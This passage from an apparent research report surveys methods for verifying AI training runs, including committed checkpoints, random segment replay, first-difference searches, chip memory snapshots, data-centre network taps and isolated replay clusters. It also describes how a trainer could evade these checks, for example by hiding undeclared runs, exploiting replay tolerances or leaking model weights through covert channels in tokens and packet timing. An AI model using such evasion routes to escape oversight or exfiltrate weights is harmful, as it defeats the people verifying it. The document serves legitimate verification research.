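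Cao and colleagues evaluated the design by simulating 1,000 miners, without training a model. They represented training as a number of time steps and assumed that inspectors recognize half of the fabricated segments they check, so the simulation did not test how well a replay detects invented weights. It measured the blockchain's efficiency. With the best setting, 87% of the computation went into new training.

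Cao and colleagues also derive how large a fine has to be. With k checks that each expose a fabricated segment half the time, honest work pays best if the fine is at least

1 / (2^k − 1)

of the reward for the task. Five checks require a fine of about 3% of the reward, and ten require 0.1%. The calculation assumes that a miner cheats only to save on computation. A company that trains on forbidden data to get a better model may gain far more than it saves, so a regulator cannot adopt these fines.

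### Searching for the first difference between two runs

An inspector who repeats the whole run doesn't need to choose segments to replay. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes this approach for a customer who suspects that a training service has manipulated a model. The customer asks an inspector to train the model again from the same data, settings and seeds. The trainer and the inspector each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the two roots match, all the checkpoints match. If not, the trainer and the inspector look for the first checkpoint that differs.

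Suppose a run has 1,024 segments, numbered from 0, and the trainer fabricated segment 300. The leaves of each tree are the hashes of the weights at the end of each segment.

1. Both sides reveal the two hashes just below their roots. The left-hand ones, which cover segments 0 to 511, differ, so the first difference is in that half.
2. They go one level down. The hashes for segments 0 to 255 agree, so the first difference lies between 256 and 511.
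3. They continue in the same way, always going left if the left-hand hashes differ and right if they agree. After ten comparisons only segment 300 is left.
4. Both sides agree on the weights at the end of segment 299. A judge loads these weights, replays segment 300 and sees whose hash matches the result.

The search has to find the first checkpoint that differs, because a single error changes the starting point of every later segment. Even if the trainer computed segments 301 to 1,023 correctly, their checkpoints would still differ from the inspector's.

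The judge repeats less than a thousandth of the run and doesn't have to trust either side. An inspector who raises a false alarm loses the dispute in step 4. If the trainer refuses to reveal a hash in time, it fails the audit.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, use the same principle for a client who gives one job to two or more trainers. Hashing the model after every update would take too long, about 15 seconds each time for a model with 8 billion weights. The trainers therefore save only N checkpoints at first. If their results differ, they send all N hashes to a referee, who finds the first mismatch. Both trainers then repeat the training between the last matching checkpoint and that mismatch, saving N checkpoints within it, and continue until they reach a single update. Altogether each of them repeats

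1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the run. With 20 checkpoints per round this is about 5%, and with 100 it is 1%.

A second search narrows the dispute to one of the many operations in an update, most of which multiply large tables of numbers. The trainers list the hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs and recomputes at most that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so a client could settle a dispute about a model too large for its own computer.

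The trainers still have to commit, because otherwise a trainer could adapt its answers to the referee's questions and move the disagreement to a place where it had calculated correctly. In Arun and colleagues' design, the hash of each checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree over all the operations in the preceding update, so a trainer cannot contradict in the second search what it said in the first.

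### What the search requires

Both runs have to agree to the last bit. On real hardware they usually do not, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Different chips divide a long sum among their processors differently. Two honest runs may therefore differ from the first segment, where the search would find only a rounding difference.

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes all chips add numbers in the same order. With the library, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a widely used AI chip, and almost five times as long on an older T4. Partial training of a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. The library uses 32 bits per number and works on one chip at a time, while large runs use shorter numbers and spread each update over many chips. Arun and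 colleagues also implemented the search, but they measured only the library's speed.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes calculating with 64 bits and rounding the results to 32. The rounding usually removes the small differences between chips. But if a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers, one chip may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the inspector copies those decisions. In tests, this method produced identical weights on three types of GPU, for an image network with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

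Arun and colleagues put the rounding logs at 18 MB per update for GPT-2, which would come to 1.8 TB for a run of 100,000 updates. They also note that the method fails if the difference between two chips' results ever grows beyond the extra digits. *OVIG* estimates that logging the rounding takes more than a thousand times as much storage as comparing gradients within a tolerance.

The search also needs at least one honest run. If two trainers report the same false result, no dispute arises. If every trainer cheats in a different way, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining trainer's false result. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude and don't rent computers in the same data centre. For a large commercial model, that means finding a second organisation with a comparable cluster and letting it see the code and all the data.

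### When nobody has to draw segments

The trainer gains nothing from knowing how the search works, because the trainer's root covers every checkpoint and one false segment among 1,024 changes the root. If the arithmetic is exact and the second run is honest, the search always finds that segment, while ten random draws would include it only about 1% of the time.

An inspectorate that cannot repeat every run again needs a draw to choose which ones to repeat. If it repeats one run in 20, the trainers must not know which one until they have committed. It could instead use the same amount of computation to replay ten of the 200 segments in every run.

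| Fabricated segments out of 200 | One run in 20 repeated in full | Ten segments replayed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 66% |

*Chance of catching the trainer.*

With the same amount of compute, replaying a few segments of every run is never worse than replaying whole runs, and is usually much better. Replaying a whole run makes sense if inspectors have a specific suspicion, or if they are worried about one small change, such as a backdoor, and have enough compute to be certain.

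The search can also help settle disputes about a random replay. Suppose an inspector reports that segment 120 failed and the trainer insists it was correct. If both use exactly repeatable arithmetic, they can compare hashes within that segment until they find the first operation on which they disagree. A third party can then check that operation without replaying the segment.

### Far below frontier size, with untested draws

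The largest version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, has 405 billion weights. That is about 800,000 times as many as the largest network in the SciCheck tests and 400 times as many as the largest model that Arun and colleagues trained in full. The *OVIG* tests used a language model with 4 billion weights, but most of them trained only about 25 million of those weights. One test trained about a billion, but it included only honest runs. Xia and colleagues came closest to the size of current models when they exactly replayed fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

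Committing scales easily because the hashing is simple and can be split across chips. Comparing a replay's result with the committed checkpoint is less certain to work at frontier scale. The tolerances in these tests come mostly from training on single chips, but a frontier run adds up gradients from thousands of chips. None of these tests shows how much an honest run and its replay would differ at that scale.

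No team has tested its source of randomness against a trainer that tries to exploit it. A network with 100,000 weights would be large enough for such a test, with one team acting as the trainer, another as the inspector, and a public beacon supplying the randomness. The first team could submit roots late, withdraw them, claim to have lost checkpoints or interrupt the beacon, and see whether any of these tactics gets it a second random draw of segments.

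| System | What the trainer commits to | Who or what chooses | What the tests covered | Most weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues | A root after every pass | Hash of the next block | Ten replays per run, drawn in advance, without a ledger | 0.5 million |
| *OVIG* | Two roots after training | Both roots hashed with a later block hash or beacon value | A check of every segment, and fees on a test blockchain | About 1 billion |
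| *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* | A list of hashes after training | One inspector's secret, or numbers from five inspectors | Fabricated runs on one computer | About 41 million |
| SEDULity, by Cao and colleagues | A hash after every segment | Each inspector, from an unspecified source | A simulation without training | None |
| Verde, by Arun and colleagues | A hash of the result, then of earlier checkpoints | Nobody, since a search finds the first difference | The speed of repeatable arithmetic | 1 billion (8 billion in part) |
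| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | One root over all checkpoints | Nobody, since a search finds the first difference | Exact repetition on three types of GPU | 117 million |

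## Does a record committed in time show what the chips did?

Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips. It trains a chatbot on 600 of them, commits to a root every evening, and passes all ten replays. On the other 400, it trains a second model on forbidden data and leaves it out of the record. No hash or replay will reveal the second model, because they cover only the training in the record.

An inspection can support three separate claims about a training run:

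| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The record has not changed since the deadline | The commitment |
| The recorded segments follow from their declared starts, data and settings | The replay of a random sample, provided the trainer committed before the draw |
| The record describes what the hardware ran | Evidence from the chips, cables or power supply |

### A true record of the wrong run

Replaying a segment repeats its arithmetic but does not show how many chips originally did it or how long they took. The company could therefore declare that the chatbot had occupied all 1,000 chips, and every segment would still pass.

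Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. In the search, inspectors have to account for the chips in known data centres and also rule out hidden ones. Replaying a committed log does not help find a hidden data centre. For that, Shavit would rely on a register of chip owners that starts at the factories. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

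In a known data centre, inspectors can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Over 100 days, 1,000 chips provide 100,000 chip-days. The number of calculations in the declared run follows from the size of the model and the amount of data, but chips never reach their theoretical top speed. If the trainer says its chips ran at 40% of top speed, the declared run may account for all 100,000 chip-days. If they actually ran at 50%, the run took only 80,000, leaving 20,000 for something else. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, would take 3,640 days on a single H100 chip at top speed, or 7,280 at half speed, so the 20,000 spare chip-days would be enough to train two such models.

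Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how efficiently the declared run could have used the chips. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power a run should draw. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which could expose an undeclared run without evidence from the hardware.

Inspectors could also make some chips unsuitable for large training runs, so that those chips need less accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for answering questions but not for exchanging gradients, because an answer of a thousand words is a few kilobytes, while a gradient for a model with 10 billion weights is 20 GB at two bytes per weight. Scher and Thiergart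 think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, but they warn that better methods for training across many sites could weaken the limit.

### Snapshots of chip memory

Shavit's proposal takes evidence from the chips themselves. It works in four steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds weights. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the copy contains only a slice of it.
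2. The firmware hashes the slice. It stores the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. In the second case, the chip resumes work only after the server has confirmed receipt. The trainer keeps the slice itself.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the trainer's chips at random. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
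4. For every hash they find, the trainer must name a training log that leads to it. The inspectors can then have the run replayed from an earlier checkpoint up to the snapshot, and compare the result with the slice.

A trainer with an undeclared run has no log it wants to show for these hashes. It can hardly use another run's log, because even a slice rounded to one bit per weight has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values.

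The number of chips to inspect depends on what share c of the trainer's chips took part in the undeclared run. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average and inspectors come every t days, each inspected chip exposes the run with a probability of about

c · (1 − e^(−f·t))

Shavit's examples include a run of 1.27 × 10^26 calculations, which would occupy about 4,030 H100 chips for a year. If the trainer owns 100,000 chips, c is 4%. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, the factor in brackets is 95%, so each inspected chip has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. Inspecting 60 chips a year is enough for a 90% chance of detection. If the trainer owns ten million chips, inspectors need to check about 6,000 a year. A run the size of GPT-3 is much harder to find, and would take 24,300 chip inspections a year even among 100,000 chips.

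An inspector cannot tell from a slice of weights whether it came from a large run or a small one, so trainers would have to keep logs of small runs too. A trainer could try to pass off one long run as many short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. To allow fine-tuning, the rule would need an exception for runs that continue from a model with its own log.

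The firmware also has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies by program. Some owners use AI chips for climate models and other non-AI work, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI work. Until it can, Shavit expects some chips will have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the others. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

Even on monitored chips, the trainer might find a false log that leads to the true snapshot. Shavit therefore requires a protocol to accept honest logs with high probability, and to ensure that producing a false log that passes takes so much computation, ideally far more than the original run, that nobody would attempt it. Shavit left open which protocol could meet both requirements.

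### Recording the traffic of a data centre

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, published Plan A. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which both countries regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. The deal depends on each side being able to check the other's data centres. One method in the plan is to record network traffic and replay a sample of it.

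*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how such recording could work. All cables between the data centre and the outside world run through a device that hashes the content of the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspector over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre diverts part of the light to the trainer, which can check that only hashes are leaving. The trainer stores the traffic itself. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, the trainer produces the matching traffic, and a separate facility runs the declared model on the questions in that traffic to check whether it gives the same answers.

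This record is better than a training log because the trainer doesn't decide what goes into it, and so cannot leave out anything that passed through the cable. Sampling works as it does with segments. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

A trainer could still hide messages in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the exact timing of data packets or the numbers in their headers. The device therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the free header fields with random numbers from a joint coin toss between trainer and inspector.

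The design is mainly for data centres that answer customers' questions. During a training run, little needs to cross the boundary except the data going in and the finished model coming out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent hidden computing inside the data centre. It is meant to stop the trainer from secretly getting the results out, but this would not hinder a trainer who can use the hidden model inside the data centre and needs to send out only a few conclusions.

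Taps on the cables between chips could record the gradients the chips exchange, which would be much more direct evidence of training, but these cables carry far more data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unresolved questions, such as whether the light needs amplifying after the splitter and whether manufacturers could make enough of the equipment. The note recommends starting with a demonstration for inference (running a finished model). Nobody has yet tested the complete device for the outer boundary either. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second.

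Researchers have also proposed checking that a data centre is not training at all. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) bases such checks on a difference between inference and training. A deployed model can answer each question separately, using the same fixed weights, but each training update depends on all the earlier ones. The paper calls workloads that can be split into separate parts compartmentalized, and argues that a data centre could not pass the checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. The operator would not have to reveal confidential information.

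An inspector could use such checks on the 400 chips in the opening example, but the checks would not rule out every contribution to training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its attempts at tasks by running inference, so a data centre that only runs a model could supply attempts for a training run elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore still have to track where the data centre's output goes.

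### What fits inside the tolerance

The hash of a checkpoint fixes every bit, but inspectors have to allow for drift in an honest replay. A false segment that stays within their tolerance will pass. If the trainer falsifies every segment by less than the tolerance, replaying more segments will not expose it.

For one of the networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested with SciCheck, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance that the weights travelled during a segment. A rough calculation shows what that range means. If all updates moved the weights in the same direction, leaving out a share q of them at the end of a segment would cause an error of q. If they moved in unrelated directions, the distance would grow only with the square root of the number of updates, and the error would be

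√q

The partly computed segment that passed in the SciCheck tests is close to the second case. With 15 of the 50 updates missing, the formula gives 0.55, and the measured error was 0.58.

By this estimate, a trainer could leave out 35 of the 50 updates in every segment if the tolerance were 0.84, but none if it were 0.05.

Even a small tolerance can let a trainer steadily push the weights in one direction. Suppose each of 200 segments moves the weights by a distance of 1, in unrelated directions. The whole run then moves them about 14, the square root of 200. If the trainer shifts the end of every segment by 0.05 in the same direction, the shifts add up to 10. In practice, later training would probably undo part of this, and *OVIG* found no such manipulation in its tests that worked as intended when inspectors compared gradients. But inspectors should look at the errors of all the replayed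 segments together, and investigate if they keep pointing in the same direction, even if each one is within the tolerance.

Network taps have the same problem, because a replay of a language model's answers also has to tolerate some deviations. Drawing on an earlier study, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a trainer could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the trainer could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would yield only about a thousand bits a day.

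A tolerance also makes accusations harder to prove. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that a mismatch may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Inspection deters less if the trainer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. Both sides therefore have to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how far an investigation may go.

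### If training repeated bit for bit

If a replay always gave exactly the same result, the inspector would not need a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most inference can already be replayed exactly. Ordinary, unmodified software gave identical results every time, as long as the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the division of work among chips and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were programs in which several parts of a chip add their results to the same number in whatever order they finish. In the tests, only some models with compressed weights used such programs.

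Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. In one test, it matched the chip on all 71 million intermediate values. An inspector could therefore recompute some workloads without owning the trainer's type of chip.

Neither result covers training, where the software that computes gradients uses unordered additions more often. Cankaya notes that fixed-order alternatives exist, and that developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. Xia and colleagues' exact replay of 2,100 fine-tuning steps also suggests that the obstacle is mainly cost and scale.

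Imitating a training run on ordinary processors would require a lot of hardware. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and trains on 4 million tokens per update. If the program had the same overhead for training as Cankaya estimates for inference, a thousand server processors would take most of a day to replay one segment of 500 updates. That might be acceptable for ten segments, but the largest models would need thousands of times as much computation.

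If replay reproduced the training exactly, comparing hashes would be enough, and the trainer would no longer have to hand over the end weights. A segment missing a single update would fail, so the formula for the chance of passing would no longer need an exception for partly computed segments.

The replay would also usually expose a trainer that declared the wrong type of chip, because different chips and software versions round differently. The division of work among chips can leave traces too. But even an exact replay would reveal nothing about a second run on other chips.

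The protocol would need a rule to protect honest trainers from hardware faults, because a single undetected bit flip during training would make a segment fail replay. The rule might let the inspector narrow the difference down to one operation and then judge whether it looks like a fault.

### Opening segments in an isolated cluster

A computer that replays a segment has to load the weights and data, which may be the trainer's most valuable secrets. In Shavit's plan, that computer is the trusted cluster, which reports only a verdict. The inspector receives only hashes of the log, possibly with some basic figures such as the distances between checkpoints. The inspector gives the cluster the hashes of the chosen segments, the trainer supplies the contents, and the cluster checks that the contents match the hashes before replaying them.

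The same cluster can run programs that check whether the training followed the rules. They could, for example, search a sample of the data for forbidden material or measure how well the model performs certain tasks. Both sides have to agree on these programs beforehand, because an inspector who could ask any question could extract the secrets one answer at a time.

The inspector has to be sure that the cluster calculates correctly, and the trainer has to be sure that it cannot send data out or keep it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart call such a jointly trusted facility "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single method can prove a chip free of tampering by a highly capable adversary. Someone could have altered the chip's design, manufacture or packaging, and nobody could repair that later.

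Cankaya proposes a system in which no machine needs the trust of both sides. The trainer and the inspector each supply computers that they trust. These computers recompute the same workload in isolation, and the two sides compare the results before releasing anything. If the trainer's computer falsely reports a pass, the inspector's computer will report a different result. If the inspector's computer adds secrets to its report, the trainer can see that the report differs from the agreed format. Simple separate devices do the hashing and comparing, so neither side has to rely on a complicated chip to control what information leaves. No confidential data leave the trainer's premises, even in encrypted form.

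Exact repetition would help here too, because if the two computers' results differ slightly, a segment near the tolerance limit may pass on one and fail on the other.

In a simpler arrangement, only the inspecting side trusts the replay machine. Plan A treats this as sufficient. The trainer then depends on the room's isolation to prevent leaks. If a hidden channel leaked 1,000 bits a second, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to get out, but a 10 KB description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Strict limits on outgoing data therefore protect a model's weights much better than they protect the ideas behind it or a customer's private messages.

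The cluster also has to reproduce the trainer's calculations closely enough, which is difficult if it uses different chips. Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of chip but concedes that maintaining them may be quite hard. Trainers could do some of the work in their own data centres instead, for example by recomputing extra checkpoints within a segment when the inspector asks for them.

Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle make the cluster unnecessary. In 2023 Shavit judged them too inefficient for long sequences of updates on models with billions of weights. Cankaya keeps them as a second option, in case they become practical.

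Governments that cannot build such a facility soon enough could agree to more physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections inside data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Cankaya's system also needs guards, cameras and inspections of the wiring. Inspectors could replace much of the monitoring equipment, but not the replay, because they cannot read a chip's weights by looking at it.

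### Checking the declared code

A replay confirms that the declared code turns the declared starting weights and data into the declared end weights. The inspector still has to find out what the code does. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate research task and call for tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial replay.

The check has to cover at least these points:

- The code uses only inputs from the committed record. If its behaviour depended on the date or the name of the computer, it could do one thing in the trainer's data centre and another in the cluster.
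- The end weights result from training. As with the table of stored answers described earlier, a program could otherwise return them without doing any work.
- The data are in a form that inspectors can examine. Code can turn numbers that look random into readable documents, so a search of the raw files might find nothing.
- All the weights belong to the declared model. A large network could contain a second, separate one that trains on its own data, and every segment would still replay correctly.

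Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can answer such questions for every possible program. An inspectorate can avoid the problem by limiting which programs it accepts. It could publish a set of approved building blocks, such as standard layers, optimizers and data readers, and require a detailed review of anything else. A new kind of optimizer would need only one review, and other trainers could use it afterwards.

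Shavit considers requiring a server trusted by the inspector to approve and sign code before monitored chips may run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. This would slow down researchers who change their code several times a day. Most trainers would probably find it easier to commit to the code and have it reviewed later.

Trainers may resist even that, because their code can contain methods that competitors do not know. The review could take place in the isolated cluster, using programs that report only whether the code follows the rules. Scher and Thiergart also suggest using AI systems that both sides trust to examine confidential material and disclose only an agreed answer. The two sides would then have to agree on a model and inspect its training as well.
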